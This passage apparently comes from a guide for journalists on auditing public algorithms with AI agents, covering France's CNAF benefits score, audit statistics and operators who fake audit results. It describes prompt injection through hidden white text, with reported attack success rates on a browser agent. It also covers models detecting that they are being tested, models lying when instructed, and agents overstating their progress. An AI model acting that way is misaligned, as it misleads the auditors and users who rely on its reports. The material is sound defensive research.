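A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to keep software out. The researchers chose not to bypass CAPTCHAs or disguise the agent, so a better model would not have helped with those sites. Navigation failures are more of a problem, because a site that hides its request form so well that the agent can't find it may be among the worst offenders, yet it is left out of the results. The researchers acknowledge this and say they chose the cautious option.

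Even on the sites it finished, the agent was weakest at noticing hidden information, such as a disguised link or instructions inside a section that it had to expand. It caught only 40.5% of these cases, compared with 90.9% of the cases where a site added needless steps, which it could usually see on one screen. The researchers suggest having the agent open every collapsible section before it judges a page and keep a list of key facts as it goes.

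The agent found excessive barriers on nearly half of the unlabelled sites it completed. Running it cost about 52 cents a site, or roughly $240 for all 456, so a newsroom could afford to repeat such a survey every month. Sun and colleagues recommend using the agent to flag suspicious cases and having people judge the borderline ones.

### Benefits and visa portals

None of those 456 sites belonged to a government. The method should transfer best to the parts of a public service that anyone can open. An agent could visit 300 councils' websites and record how many pages a resident must read to find the housing benefit form, whether two pages give different deadlines, and whether residents can apply without a smartphone. The researchers have published their labelling guide and the human labels, which would save a newsroom some preparation, but the newsroom would still need to label a sample of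 public portals itself and include examples from benefits or visas in the prompt.

The agent would see much less of the application itself. Most data brokers show their whole form to any visitor, but a benefits portal may require a national login on the first screen, and a visa portal may require a passport number and a fee before showing available appointments. Later questions can depend on earlier answers, so even a tester with a real account sees only the questions for one set of circumstances. Entering made-up answers could break the law, and so could submitting them.

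To get the missing part, the newsroom could ask people who are about to apply anyway to record their screens, remove the personal details, and have an agent list the steps and the time each took. This would give far fewer cases than a survey of open websites, but they would include the screens that matter most to applicants.

"Manipulative" may also be the wrong charge against a public body. A broker may have a financial reason to discourage requests, but a council's confusing form may just be badly designed. An identity check that is excessive for a data request can also be reasonable when money is at stake. Auditors would do better to report what the obstacle was and whom it stopped. In France, that can be enough for a legal challenge to succeed. After several organisations challenged the failings of ANEF, the online service for foreigners in the country, the highest administrative court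 ordered the state to guarantee normal access. According to the Conseil d'État's *Public services*, a body that runs a public service must ensure that people can actually complete its procedures.

### The French family benefits score

France's family benefits agency, the CNAF, scores the people it pays, but no portal displays the scores. Every month, software uses their records to estimate how likely each household is to have been overpaid. The score runs from 0 to 1, and the system covers 32 million people, counting everyone in the households, according to *CAF* by La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group that has campaigned against the system since 2022. A high score can lead to a home visit from an investigator, who may question neighbours and examine the person's bank records. The software selects nearly seven in ten of the people who face these inspections.

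Outsiders got the code in stages. In 2021, Lighthouse Reports and a journalist from AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, received a version with the variable names blacked out. They appealed and lost. La Quadrature du Net and Changer de Cap, a collective that supports benefit recipients, then persuaded the French commission on access to documents that the CNAF should release the old versions. In 2023 the newspaper Le Monde obtained two older versions in full and the current one with most of its variable names hidden.

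Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine* describes the reporters' analysis of the version used from 2014 to 2020, a logistic regression much simpler than Rotterdam's 500 decision trees. Each of its 33 variables has a few possible values, and each value adds a fixed number of points between −0.81 and +0.89. The software sums these points and converts the total to a score with the same formula as in Rotterdam. The points are written into the code, so there is no separate model file to request, and anyone with the code and a person's details can calculate that person's score.

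The reporters had the code but not the recipients' details, so they invented types of recipient. For each type, they fixed a few facts, varied everything else, and calculated the lowest, highest and average score. They counted scores of 0.6 or more as high risk, since 89% of the people the software flagged had scored in that range. The average score was 0.33 for a family with a stable income and 0.66 for someone who worked while receiving disability benefit.

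Small changes in behaviour could matter too. The score fell if a recipient had emailed the agency in the last two months, rose if the last email was three or four months old, and fell again at five months. The timing of that email alone could move someone with a score of 0.52 across the threshold.

The averages are less reliable than they look, because the reporters assumed that every total between the lowest and the highest was equally common. Real people's totals bunch together, and some combinations of facts hardly ever occur. Lighthouse acknowledges that it didn't know how the variables were correlated, so its invented types may score higher or lower than the people they represent. The weights are not in doubt, because the code shows that receiving disability benefit raised the score and a high income lowered it sharply.

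The CNAF answered that the model was meant to sort files by complexity and that some checks found the agency owed the recipient money. But according to a training manual that Le Monde obtained, the agency trained the current model to detect overpayments of at least €600 a month over six months or more. Of the investigations triggered by the model since 2019, 35% ended with the recipient repaying money, and 17% found that the agency owed the recipient. About 15% of random checks in 2016 and 2017 found that the recipient owed money, so the model probably finds overpayments more often than random selection, though the figures come from different years. Without a figure for underpayments in random checks, it's unclear from the 17% whether the model picks out complicated files.

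The dispute has been in court since 2024, when La Quadrature du Net and other groups brought a case. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that an internal CNAF study from 2025 recognised the model's discriminatory effects. On 15 January 2026, the agency published the code for its current model, which had been in use only since that month. The groups had to ask separately for the code in use when they sued, as their court filing explains (La Quadrature du Net (2026)). Recipients therefore can't use the published code to check a score from 2025.

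### Asking people for their own scores

Real recipients' files would supply what the invented types lacked. In a data donation, affected people give auditors their own records, scores or letters. According to Lighthouse Reports' *France's Digital Inquisition*, only the person concerned, or someone acting for them, can get a CNAF score, and only by requesting it under data protection law. La Quadrature du Net's *Fight against algorithmic social control* invites anyone who has had a check, or is curious, to ask the agencies for their scores and an explanation. It promises sample emails and asks people to get in touch. Changer de Cap and partners run a newer website, Espace de droits, with tools that help recipients request their data and challenge decisions.

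The CNAF recalculates scores on the first of each month, so a person who was checked in March should request the March score and the values behind it, not the current ones. They should also ask why the agency chose to check them, because a letter announcing a check doesn't prove that they had a high score. La Quadrature du Net (2026) reports that several thousand of the checks each year begin with a request from the police.

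European law requires the agency to answer within a month, or within three if requests are complex or numerous. The agency may still refuse. *Un homme réclamait ses données personnelles auprès de son département* (Boero, 2026) reports that a court in Pau rejected a man's attempt to get his data from the local authority. *Décision automatisée* (Wery, 2025) explains that people subject to a fully automated decision have a stronger right, and must get enough information to understand the logic behind it. The CNAF could reply that an investigator makes the decision and the software only chooses the file. It is safer to ask for the score as well, because it is personal data whoever makes the decision.

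One person can write such a letter without help. AI would be more useful when 500 people do it, because somebody has to keep track of 500 deadlines and read replies that arrive as scans, tables and paragraphs of legal text. An agent could do most of that:

1. Ask each volunteer a few questions and draft the request, which the volunteer checks and sends.
2. Note the deadline and draft a reminder or complaint if the agency misses it.
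3. Extract the score, the month, the model version and the variables from each reply, with a link to the line they came from.
4. Recalculate the score with the matching version of the code, if it is public.
5. List the cases where the two scores differ, or where a variable contradicts what the volunteer says.

The last step could produce the best evidence. If the CNAF still lists a child who moved out two years ago, the volunteer can prove the error with one document, and the reporters can look for the same error in other replies. The replies also reveal debts, illnesses and family breakdowns, so volunteers should know who will read them, and the agent should run on the newsroom's own machines if possible. No one seems to have published a test of an AI agent doing this with benefit scores. The individual steps are familiar office work for a language model, but if it misread a decimal point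 in a scanned letter, the mistake would look like a government error.

Regulators can also act on pooled cases. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers, partly about automated decisions to suspend their accounts. The CNIL, France's data protection regulator, passed the complaint to its Dutch counterpart and cooperated in the case. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber almost €825 million over automated decisions about drivers, according to the CNIL's *Décisions automatisées : sanction de près de 825 millions d’euros à l’encontre d’UBER*. The case took six years and involved a company, not a government, but it shows that a group far too small for a national survey can start a serious investigation.

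### Who volunteers

People who have had a bad experience are more likely to hand over their files. Suppose the agency checked 1,000 of a town's 10,000 recipients. If one in ten of the people it checked hands over their file, and one in a hundred of the others does, the newsroom gets 100 files from people who were checked and 90 from people who weren't. More than half of its volunteers were checked, compared with a tenth of all recipients in the town.

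Comparisons between groups can go wrong in the same way. If the agency checks single mothers and couples equally often, but a single mothers' association tells its members about the project after every check, the donated files will show far more checks on single mothers solely because of the recruiting. The people with most to fear may be missing altogether. In Rotterdam, many of the people the city had investigated were afraid to talk to reporters.

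AI could widen or narrow the range of people who take part. An agent that handles the letters in Arabic or Turkish would bring in people who would not have managed the French form. But if volunteers have to upload documents to a website, most of them will be people who are comfortable doing that.

It helps to recruit people in places unconnected with checks, such as libraries or food banks, and to sign them up before they know their scores. The newsroom should record how it found each person. It can also use published figures on who receives benefits to give more weight to types of recipient who are underrepresented among its volunteers. Weighting can correct for age or family type if the newsroom has recorded them, but not for the anger or fear that may affect who volunteers.

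Some findings don't depend on who volunteers. If the agency's score for one woman doesn't match what its own code produces, or if its records have her address wrong or count a child twice, that is an error no matter how the reporters met her. Estimating how often such errors occur requires something closer to a random sample, and the newsroom would probably have to go back to the agency to get one.

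### Keeping an evidence log

Pages change, and an agency may fix a fault within hours of a reporter's call. A newsroom therefore needs a log that lets someone else check each finding after the original page is gone. Sun and colleagues provide a good model. They saved the pages' code, full-page screenshots and video of each session, along with the agent's steps and the outcome. They also required the agent to give, for each pattern it reported, the path it had taken and the part of the page it relied on.

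For a public portal, a log entry might contain:

| Record | What it lets someone check |
|---|---|
| Web address and saved page | The exact wording and links, including text hidden in the code |
| Date and time, with time zone | Whether the page came before or after an update |
| Full-page screenshot | What a visitor would have seen |
| Tool version | Whether a different result comes from a new model or browser program |
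| Complete prompt, with any examples | Whether the instructions pushed the agent towards an answer |
| Every click and entry | How to repeat the visit, and whether anything was submitted |
| The agent's label and its supporting text | Whether the page really supports the label |
| Outcome, including failures | How many portals the results leave out |
| Reviewer's name and correction | Which findings a person has confirmed |

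The saved page and the screenshot can differ, because a site may load its text after the page opens or show visitors different things, so it is worth keeping both. The software, not the agent, should record the time and the clicks. In the data broker study, the agent's program sometimes reported success on forms the agent had only half explored, and an agent's account of its visit could contain the same mistake.

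Donated letters need an entry too, with the date the volunteer received the letter, what they agreed to, and whether anyone has removed names or other details. The original should stay in a separate, encrypted store, so that a reporter can show the agency a redacted copy without revealing the volunteer's identity.

The newsroom can also calculate a hash for each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Sending the hashes to a lawyer or a timestamping service on the day of collection helps show that the files haven't changed since. Hashes stored only on the newsroom's own server prove little, because it could replace a file and its hash together. The sending takes a few minutes to automate, and it has to happen at the time of collection.

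## How many tests and how much access a finding needs

A newsroom can log every test accurately and still have too little evidence for a finding. Suppose the welfare city's fraud model flagged 14 of 100 single parents and 10 of 100 other recipients. If the true rates were the same for both groups, chance would still produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. Even if the true rates were 14% and 10%, a sample this small would detect the difference only about one time in seven.

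### How many cases to collect

The number of cases depends on two risks. The significance level is the chance of reporting a gap when there is none, and auditors usually accept 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a gap that does exist, and the usual target is 80%. For two groups of equal size, a standard formula gives the number of cases needed in each:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

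Here p₁ and p₂ are the true flag rates. The values of z come from the normal distribution: z₁ is 1.96 for a significance level of 5%, and z₂ is 0.84 for a power of 80%. With flag rates of 10% and 14%, the arithmetic is:

- (1.96 + 0.84)² = 7.84
- 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.14 × 0.86 = 0.2104
- (0.10 − 0.14)² = 0.0016
- n = 7.84 × 0.2104 / 0.0016 ≈ 1,030

The newsroom therefore needs results for about 2,060 people, and it would still miss a real gap of this size one time in five. Smaller gaps need far more cases because the formula divides by the square of the gap:

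| True flag rates | Gap | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 14% | 4 points | About 1,030 |
| 10% and 12% | 2 points | About 3,830 |
| 10% and 11% | 1 point | About 14,700 |

If the minority group, which has the 14% rate, contains fewer than about 590 people, the test cannot reach 80% power, no matter how many cases come from the other group. A newsroom that audits a small town may therefore have to combine several years of data, or data from several towns that use the same model.

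The formula also assumes that each case adds new information. An AI agent can easily ask a chatbot the same 40 questions a hundred times each, but the 4,000 answers mostly show how the chatbot handles those 40 questions. If the newsroom wants to know how often residents get wrong answers, it should write more questions rather than repeating the same ones.

Auditors need far fewer cases if they can run each person through the model twice, changing only one detail, as Lighthouse did in its counterfactual test in Rotterdam. Suppose recording people as single parents newly flags 5% of them and clears 1%, again a gap of 4 points. Fewer than 300 people would be enough to detect that gap, because everything else about each person stays the same. The newsroom would need to be able to run altered cases through the model, but would not need to see inside it.

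### Cheap tests and false alarms

Rotterdam's model had 315 inputs. Suppose reporters had the outcome of every investigation, split people into two groups by each input, and tested whether the model made more mistakes for one group than the other. At the 5% significance level, they should expect about 16 false alarms (315 × 0.05) even if the model's mistakes were spread evenly. Before AI agents, running 315 comparisons took enough work to discourage this kind of search. An agent can run them in minutes and write a persuasive paragraph about each false alarm.

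The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each of the 315 comparisons would then be tested at a level of about 0.016% instead of 5%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. It also makes real gaps harder to find. Detecting the difference between flag rates of 10% and 14% would now take about 2,800 cases in each group.

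A less strict method, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. The auditor ranks the results from the smallest p-value to the largest. (A p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference.) The auditor then finds the last result whose p-value is at most 5% times its rank divided by 315, and reports that result and every result ranked before it. For the tenth result, the cutoff is about 0.16%. This method suits a search for leads, while Bonferroni's correction is better for an accusation that rests on a single comparison.

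Neither correction works if the auditor hides or doesn't know how many tests were run. An agent might try several cut-offs, drop some odd cases, regroup the ages and report only the version that came out significant. It might also test after every batch of data and stop at the first significant result. With ten equal batches, that raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 19%.

The usual protection is to register the plan before anyone sees the results. The newsroom writes down the question, the groups, the measure, the number of cases, the reasons for excluding a case and the rule for stopping. It then deposits the dated plan with a lawyer or in a research registry that keeps it private at first, because an agency that read the plan could prepare for the test. The agent's log should record every comparison the agent ran.

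Reporters can register their tests and still explore the data. They can let the agent search half of the data freely, choose the two or three most serious gaps, and test only those on the other half. This requires more data because each half has to be large enough, but an agency's statistician would find the result much harder to dismiss.

### Trading access for queries

The formula counts cases but leaves out what the auditor can see of each one. A November 2026 experiment by Goyal, Cen and Ho found that access and testing can partly replace each other. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job, and separately varied its number of queries, its size and how much of the audited model it could access. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. The next level added the raw score behind the answer, and further levels added the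 model's internal layers, starting with the one closest to the output.

The probe's first task was to estimate the fairness gap, the difference between the rates at which a model gives a positive result to two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on invented data with five inputs and deliberately made some fairer than others. The probe was allowed between 4 and 100 queries, half from each group.

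The second task was to catch a cheating developer. On 1,500 similar classifiers, the developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different case. To hide the swap, the developer chose a similar case with the opposite answer and about the same confidence.

The third task used recorded replies from four existing language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models had been asked whether statements were true, and were sometimes instructed to deceive the user. The researchers gave the probe each question and reply, but not the instructions, and tested whether it could identify the lies.

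For the last two tasks, the study reports the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen dishonest answer as more suspicious than an honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Effect of more queries or examples | Effect of more access |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | Cut the error by 4 to 10 percentage points, with all but the smallest probes | Cut the error by 1 to 3 points |
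| Catch altered answers | None if the probe saw only answers; otherwise little gain beyond about 100 queries | Raised the score from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average |
| Detect lies by a language model | Added 0.17 without internal layers and 0.06 with them | First internal layer added 0.13; each further layer 0.01 or less |

A larger probe also cut the error in the first task by 2 to 10 points, but helped little in the other two. Even the largest probe had only 200,000 parameters, so an ordinary laptop can supply the computing power used in this study.

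The first result makes sense because a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, so an auditor can estimate it from those answers. But 100 queries would rarely be enough for a newsroom. With 50 people in each group and flag rates of 10% and 14%, a simple comparison would typically miss the true gap by about 5 points, which is more than the 4-point gap itself. The probe had an advantage because it was trained on 1,155 other classifiers with known gaps, and nobody has a thousand welfare models with known gaps to train one on.

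Access was decisive in the second task, where a probe given only yes-or-no answers stayed at about 0.50 however many queries it had. The 0.69 average is not very good either, though it includes audits with a single query per model. When the cheating was clumsier, with substitutes drawn from cases the model was unsure about, the raw score alone exposed nearly all of it. A newsroom negotiating with an agency should therefore ask for scores as well as decisions, since a score reveals little about how the model works.

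In the lie detection task, more examples could nearly make up for a lack of access. A probe with 3,000 examples and no access to internal layers scored 0.90, and one with 100 examples and access to one layer scored 0.92. With both advantages, the score was 0.98. But the probes had learned to recognise one kind of lie. On other kinds, such as denying knowledge of an answer, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 even with full access, and extra examples often made it worse. An auditor of a public chatbot can more simply request the prompt and check it for instructions to mislead anyone.

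None of these tests involved a government system. The classifiers in the first two tasks were far smaller than Rotterdam's model, and the lies in the third came from a benchmark. The paper's main charts show the best of 64 runs for each combination, so a typical audit would do somewhat worse. The exact figures won't apply to a welfare office, but the main contrast probably will, because it follows from what each task requires. An auditor can measure a pattern in honest answers by asking more questions, but can't establish that the answers are honest without something to compare them with.

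An AI agent can make up for a lack of access when outsiders can query a system many times and its answers reflect how it normally behaves, as with an ordinary public chatbot. It helps much less when the operator controls which answers the auditor gets.

### How few answers an operator would have to change

An agency that runs a newsroom's test on its own computers, as Amsterdam did, could alter the results before returning them. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) shows how little it would have to alter. Changing one person's answer moves only that person's group, so the number of changes needed is roughly:

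changes = (true gap − gap to show) × size of the smaller group

In an audit with 1,030 people in each group, the agency would need to change about 31 of the 2,060 answers to make a gap of 4 percentage points look like 1 point. If one group had only 100 people, the agency would need to change three answers in that group.

An auditor who has only the agency's answers can't detect this. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) that with a single source of answers, any manipulation that meets the fairness threshold is undetectable. Such an audit reaches a conclusion "on the compliance of the interface, not the platform". They propose comparing the answers with a second source, even an imperfect one.

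For a welfare model, the second source could be letters donated by recipients, which show what the agency decided before any audit began. The newsroom would include those people among the test cases without saying which they were. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits* calls such known cases canaries and gives the chance that they expose a cheat:

P = 1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ

If an operator changes answers at random and the auditor notices every changed canary, 100 canaries among 2,060 cases would expose at least one of 31 changes about 79% of the time. In the audit with the smaller group, 100 canaries among 1,130 cases would expose at least one of three changes only about 24% of the time. A dishonest operator wouldn't choose which answers to change at random, so most of the canaries should be people from the group whose results it would want to hide. The method also needs individual results, which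 data protection law prevented Amsterdam from sharing.

Auditors can also compare the answers with what they already know. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditor who decides beforehand which sets of answers would be plausible and treats anything else as a sign of manipulation. If the city's annual report said that the model flagged 12% of recipients, a rate of 5% in a test on a typical sample would need explaining. But the auditor's expectations have to be close to the truth, or an honest agency will appear to have manipulated its answers.

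Complex models make it easier for an operator to cheat in an audit. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues conclude that an operator whose model can fit very varied patterns can always manipulate an audit without losing much accuracy. The French benefits agency's older formula, with 33 variables and fixed points for each value, would probably be hard to falsify, because an auditor who could see enough scores would work out the points and notice any score that didn't match them. Rotterdam's model, with 500 decision trees, leaves much more room for exceptions.

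*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) lists other ways operators can mislead an auditor. They can supply unrepresentative samples, give fair-looking explanations for unfair decisions, or give auditors different answers than ordinary users get. Volkswagen used the last method on regulators, with software that detected emissions tests and reduced its cars' pollution only during the tests.

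Nobody appears to have caught a welfare agency doing the same to an audit of its model. Most agencies that want to avoid scrutiny can refuse to cooperate, as Sweden's did, which is easier and usually legal. The risk is greatest when a court or regulator orders an unwilling agency to take part in a test.

### Blocked robots and models that recognise a test

A service can treat a tester differently from other users without anyone at the agency intending to mislead. Many websites detect automated visitors by their internet address, speed or browser details. The site may then block the visitor, show a puzzle or limit the number of questions. A chatbot's supplier might also send heavy traffic to a cheaper model. The newsroom's results might then not reflect the service the public receives.

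Volunteers can provide a simple check by asking a random sample of the same questions from their own phones. If their answers differ noticeably from the agent's, the newsroom shouldn't report the agent's results as what residents experience. A sample of 50 questions would be enough to reveal that the agent was being blocked or served a different model, but not to detect a difference of a few percentage points in accuracy.

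Language models may also recognise a test from its content. In 96% of episodes in a pre-release test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a new Anthropic model considered whether it was being tested, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

A model can suspect it is being tested without changing its behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic reports how often the model recognises tests but offers little estimate of how its behaviour changes as a result. Without that estimate, an auditor can't correct for the effect, or even tell whether it makes a model look better or worse.

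The problem is probably smaller for a benefits chatbot. AISI was studying whether advanced models might misbehave, and such tests often put a model in an unusual situation. A question about housing benefit looks the same whether a tester or a tenant asks it. If each question starts a new session, the model also has no record of the 299 before it. A neat question with every relevant fact in the right order might still look like a test, so auditors should include real residents' questions, with their spelling mistakes and missing details. If the chatbot does clearly better on the neat versions, the newsroom should publish the figure for the residents' versions.

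### Is black-box access enough?

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only query a system will miss too much. A system accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and are likely to overlook rare failures. They also can't tell whether a good answer came from the model or from a filter placed after it. A system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while relying on biased reasoning, especially if its developer knows the test in advance.

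Auditors with white-box access can search for failures systematically by calculating which small changes to an input would most affect the output. They can also look for evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users' political views. If nothing in the model's internal state distinguished conservative users from liberal ones, that would be stronger evidence of equal treatment than any number of similar replies to both groups.

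The opposing case is partly about what access auditors can realistically get. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call black-box access the necessary minimum. It gives concrete evidence about the actual system, works on any kind of model and carries less risk of leaks. They also say its results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system behaves in practice, but this is true only if the operator sends the auditor's questions to the same system everyone else uses and passes on the answers unaltered.

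The experiment by Goyal and colleagues, who include Cen, supports each side on a different task. Black-box access was nearly sufficient for estimating a fairness gap but useless for catching a careful cheat. In the lie detection task, access to one internal layer gave most of the benefit, so a general demand for full access would have been excessive. But the study did not test the search for rare failures, which is one of Casper and colleagues' main concerns and a strong reason to want white-box access to a language model.

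How many tests and how much access an audit needs depend on what it is trying to show. Outputs are often enough to show that a system has a fault. The MyCity reporters needed only the chatbot's answers to show that it gave illegal advice, and Lighthouse showed that the Swedish model selected too many women without being able to query it. But outputs alone can never show that a system has no serious fault. If a chatbot answers 300 randomly chosen questions correctly, its error rate could still be as high as 1% at the 95% confidence level, and the errors might all affect the same kind of claimant.

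The word "insufficient" is therefore right for an auditor asked to certify a system, but too strong for a newsroom trying to document harm. The newsroom should not call a system fair just because its test found no harm.

Casper and colleagues also argue for outside-the-box access, meaning access to code, documentation, training data and the developer's own evaluations, because these show auditors where to look and who made each decision. People who audit governments can get these materials through records requests.

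If an agency won't release its model, it could let auditors write tests on a mock version, then run those tests on the real one for them. Casper and colleagues describe such a proposal, and Amsterdam's arrangement with Lighthouse was close to it. The agency could make the test more trustworthy by giving an audit office the model file's hash before seeing the test cases. The audit office could later check that the agency had tested the model it actually used, but would still have to rerun the test to be sure that nobody had changed the answers.

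## How the auditing tool can fail, and how to check it

When a newsroom uses an AI agent to audit a city's AI system, either system can be wrong. If reporters find that the benefits chatbot gives one group worse answers, the city can blame the software that graded the answers, and sometimes the city will be right. Most measurements of auditing tools' faults come from laboratory tests, not audits of public bodies, so the rates would differ in a real audit. The causes should be the same, because they lie in the language models that auditors use.

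### Invented facts and damaged files

Suppose a reporter gives an agent the city's 300-page contract and asks which clause lets the city audit the supplier. If the contract has no such clause, the agent should say so. But a language model produces a plausible continuation of the text it receives, and a plausible answer to that question names a clause, so the agent may name one anyway.

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, measured how often this happens. Roig generated documents from a database, so every fact in them was known, then asked 35 downloadable models about people and details the documents didn't contain. With about 24,000 words of documents (32,000 tokens), the best model invented an answer 1.19% of the time, and other leading models did so 5% to 7% of the time. With about 150,000 words, all 11 models tested at that length invented answers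 more than 10% of the time. Newer models probably do better. Models that were good at finding real facts still sometimes invented missing ones, so a newsroom trying out a tool should include questions that the documents can't answer.

If the agent quotes the passage it relied on for each answer, an ordinary program can check that the quotation is in the file. This catches invented text but not misreadings. For example, the agent might quote a real clause about auditing the supplier's accounts and present it as a right to audit the model.

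Agents can also damage the files they edit. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) describes a test of 19 models on long editing jobs from 52 professional fields. After 20 rounds of editing, three of the best models at the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, had corrupted an average of a quarter of the content. An agent that cleans a spreadsheet of benefit decisions should therefore write a program that changes a copy, instead of retyping the data. A reporter can then read the program and rerun it on the original.

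### Labels that vary between groups

Auditors often use a model to label text, for example to sort 5,000 complaints about a benefits office by subject and tone. Because the model learned from writing in which some dialects are rare or looked down on, it can mislabel text in those dialects. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports that all 19 models tested rated texts in African American Vernacular English as less professional in tone than texts in standard English, and 18 rated them as more toxic. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), one emotion-detection model wrongly detected an emotion in 25% of texts with little dialect and 60% of texts with a lot. A newsroom that used this model might report that Black claimants write more emotional complaints when the difference came from the model's errors.

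Not every test finds such a gap. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compared a model's labels with those of individual people in three datasets, and the model's error rate was mostly similar whichever group the person belonged to. In the dataset with the largest difference, the model disagreed with Black raters 38% of the time and with other groups 23% to 30% of the time. A newsroom therefore has to measure its tool's error rate for each group it wants to compare. It should also consider who does the labelling, because people from different groups may judge the same text differently.

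Error rates can also differ between groups because the texts differ. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people as hateful, and no more than 3.6% for any other group. But the statements about Black people included reclaimed slurs, which caused 8 of the 13 mistakes. When the comparison used the same sentences for every group, GLM's excess error rate for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points. Complaints from two groups of claimants can also differ in content, for instance if one group writes mostly about disability assessments and the other about late payments.

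### Models that favour related models

A language model used to grade a chatbot's answers also tends to favor answers from its own family, meaning its developer's series of related models, such as Meta's Llama. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), models from four families chose between pairs of answers 9,312 times. An answer got 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in its own family than from the other judges, although no model judged its own answers. The likely reason is familiarity. Text from its own family was about twice as predictable to a judge, token by token, and controlling for this reduced the measured effect by 61%.

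Reversing the order of the answers mattered even more, changing which one the judge picked in 55.4% of pairs.

The bias also differs between models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than their quality deserved, while Llama 3 8B scored its own too low, so an auditor can't correct for the bias by deducting the same amount for every grader. The bias matters most when comparing agencies, because a GPT grader might rank a city whose chatbot runs on GPT above one whose chatbot runs on Claude. Marking each answer separately against a welfare adviser's answer sheet avoids the order problem and leaves less room for this bias.

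### Simulated claimants who behave alike

In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 invented personas with names, backgrounds and personalities, 20 for each social group, and had each choose between two actions in everyday situations. In 48.6% of the 506 scenarios they kept, all 20 members of at least one group made the same choice. In one scenario, only a quarter of the very conservative personas filled in the census online, while every persona with another political outlook did. The researchers searched for scenarios in which groups differed, so unanimity is probably less common in other scenarios.

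Auditors could mistake a repeated stereotype for strong evidence. If 20 simulated pensioners all phoned the benefits office instead of using its website, the website would appear to fail pensioners, but the result would be closer to one stereotype repeated 20 times. Repeating the audit with another developer's model might not reveal the problem. When Alexander and colleagues repeated 306 scenarios on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, the groups' choices fell in the same order in 92.8% and 94.1% of them, respectively. Auditors can avoid the problem by using fixed scripts when the test doesn't depend on how people behave, and recordings of real applicants when it does.

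### Hidden instructions and refusals

A language model receives its instructions and the material it has to read as one stream of text, so it can mistake the material for instructions. A supplier could use white text on a white page to instruct any AI system that reads it to describe the product as independently tested. In August 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tried similar attacks on its own browser agent. They succeeded 23.6% of the time without new safeguards and 11.2% with them.

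Newer agents should be better at resisting instructions hidden in documents, and few agencies would try this on a reporter. But auditors also collect text from vendors, campaigners and anonymous members of the public. An agent that reads such text should not be able to send emails, submit forms or delete files. A program can also compare the text stored in a file with the words visible in an image of each page, and report any text that people can't see.

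Refusals are easier to notice, provided the auditor counts them. Developers train models to decline some requests, and declined cases can drop out of the results. Refusals are rare with ordinary questions about public services. The 11 models that Majithia and colleagues tested on British government information refused or otherwise failed to answer at most 1.6% of the time. At 1.6%, about 32 of 2,000 complaints would go unanswered, and those could easily be the most serious ones, such as those that describe sexual abuse or threaten suicide.

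*ANCHOR* (2026) concerns AI agents that people misuse to cause serious harm. It reports that existing auditor models either refuse to play a malicious user or fail to get the agent to behave harmfully, so the resulting risk estimates are too optimistic. A newsroom should count each refusal as an unfinished case, record its subject and group, and have a person read it.

### Errors that models share

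Running a second model is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because models from different developers learn from much of the same text and make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of tests and 42% on another. More accurate models had more errors in common. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters.

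Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven families labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences, for example by deciding whether one sentence implied the other. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and their majority view counted as correct. The formula for the number of independent votes in a panel is:

independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

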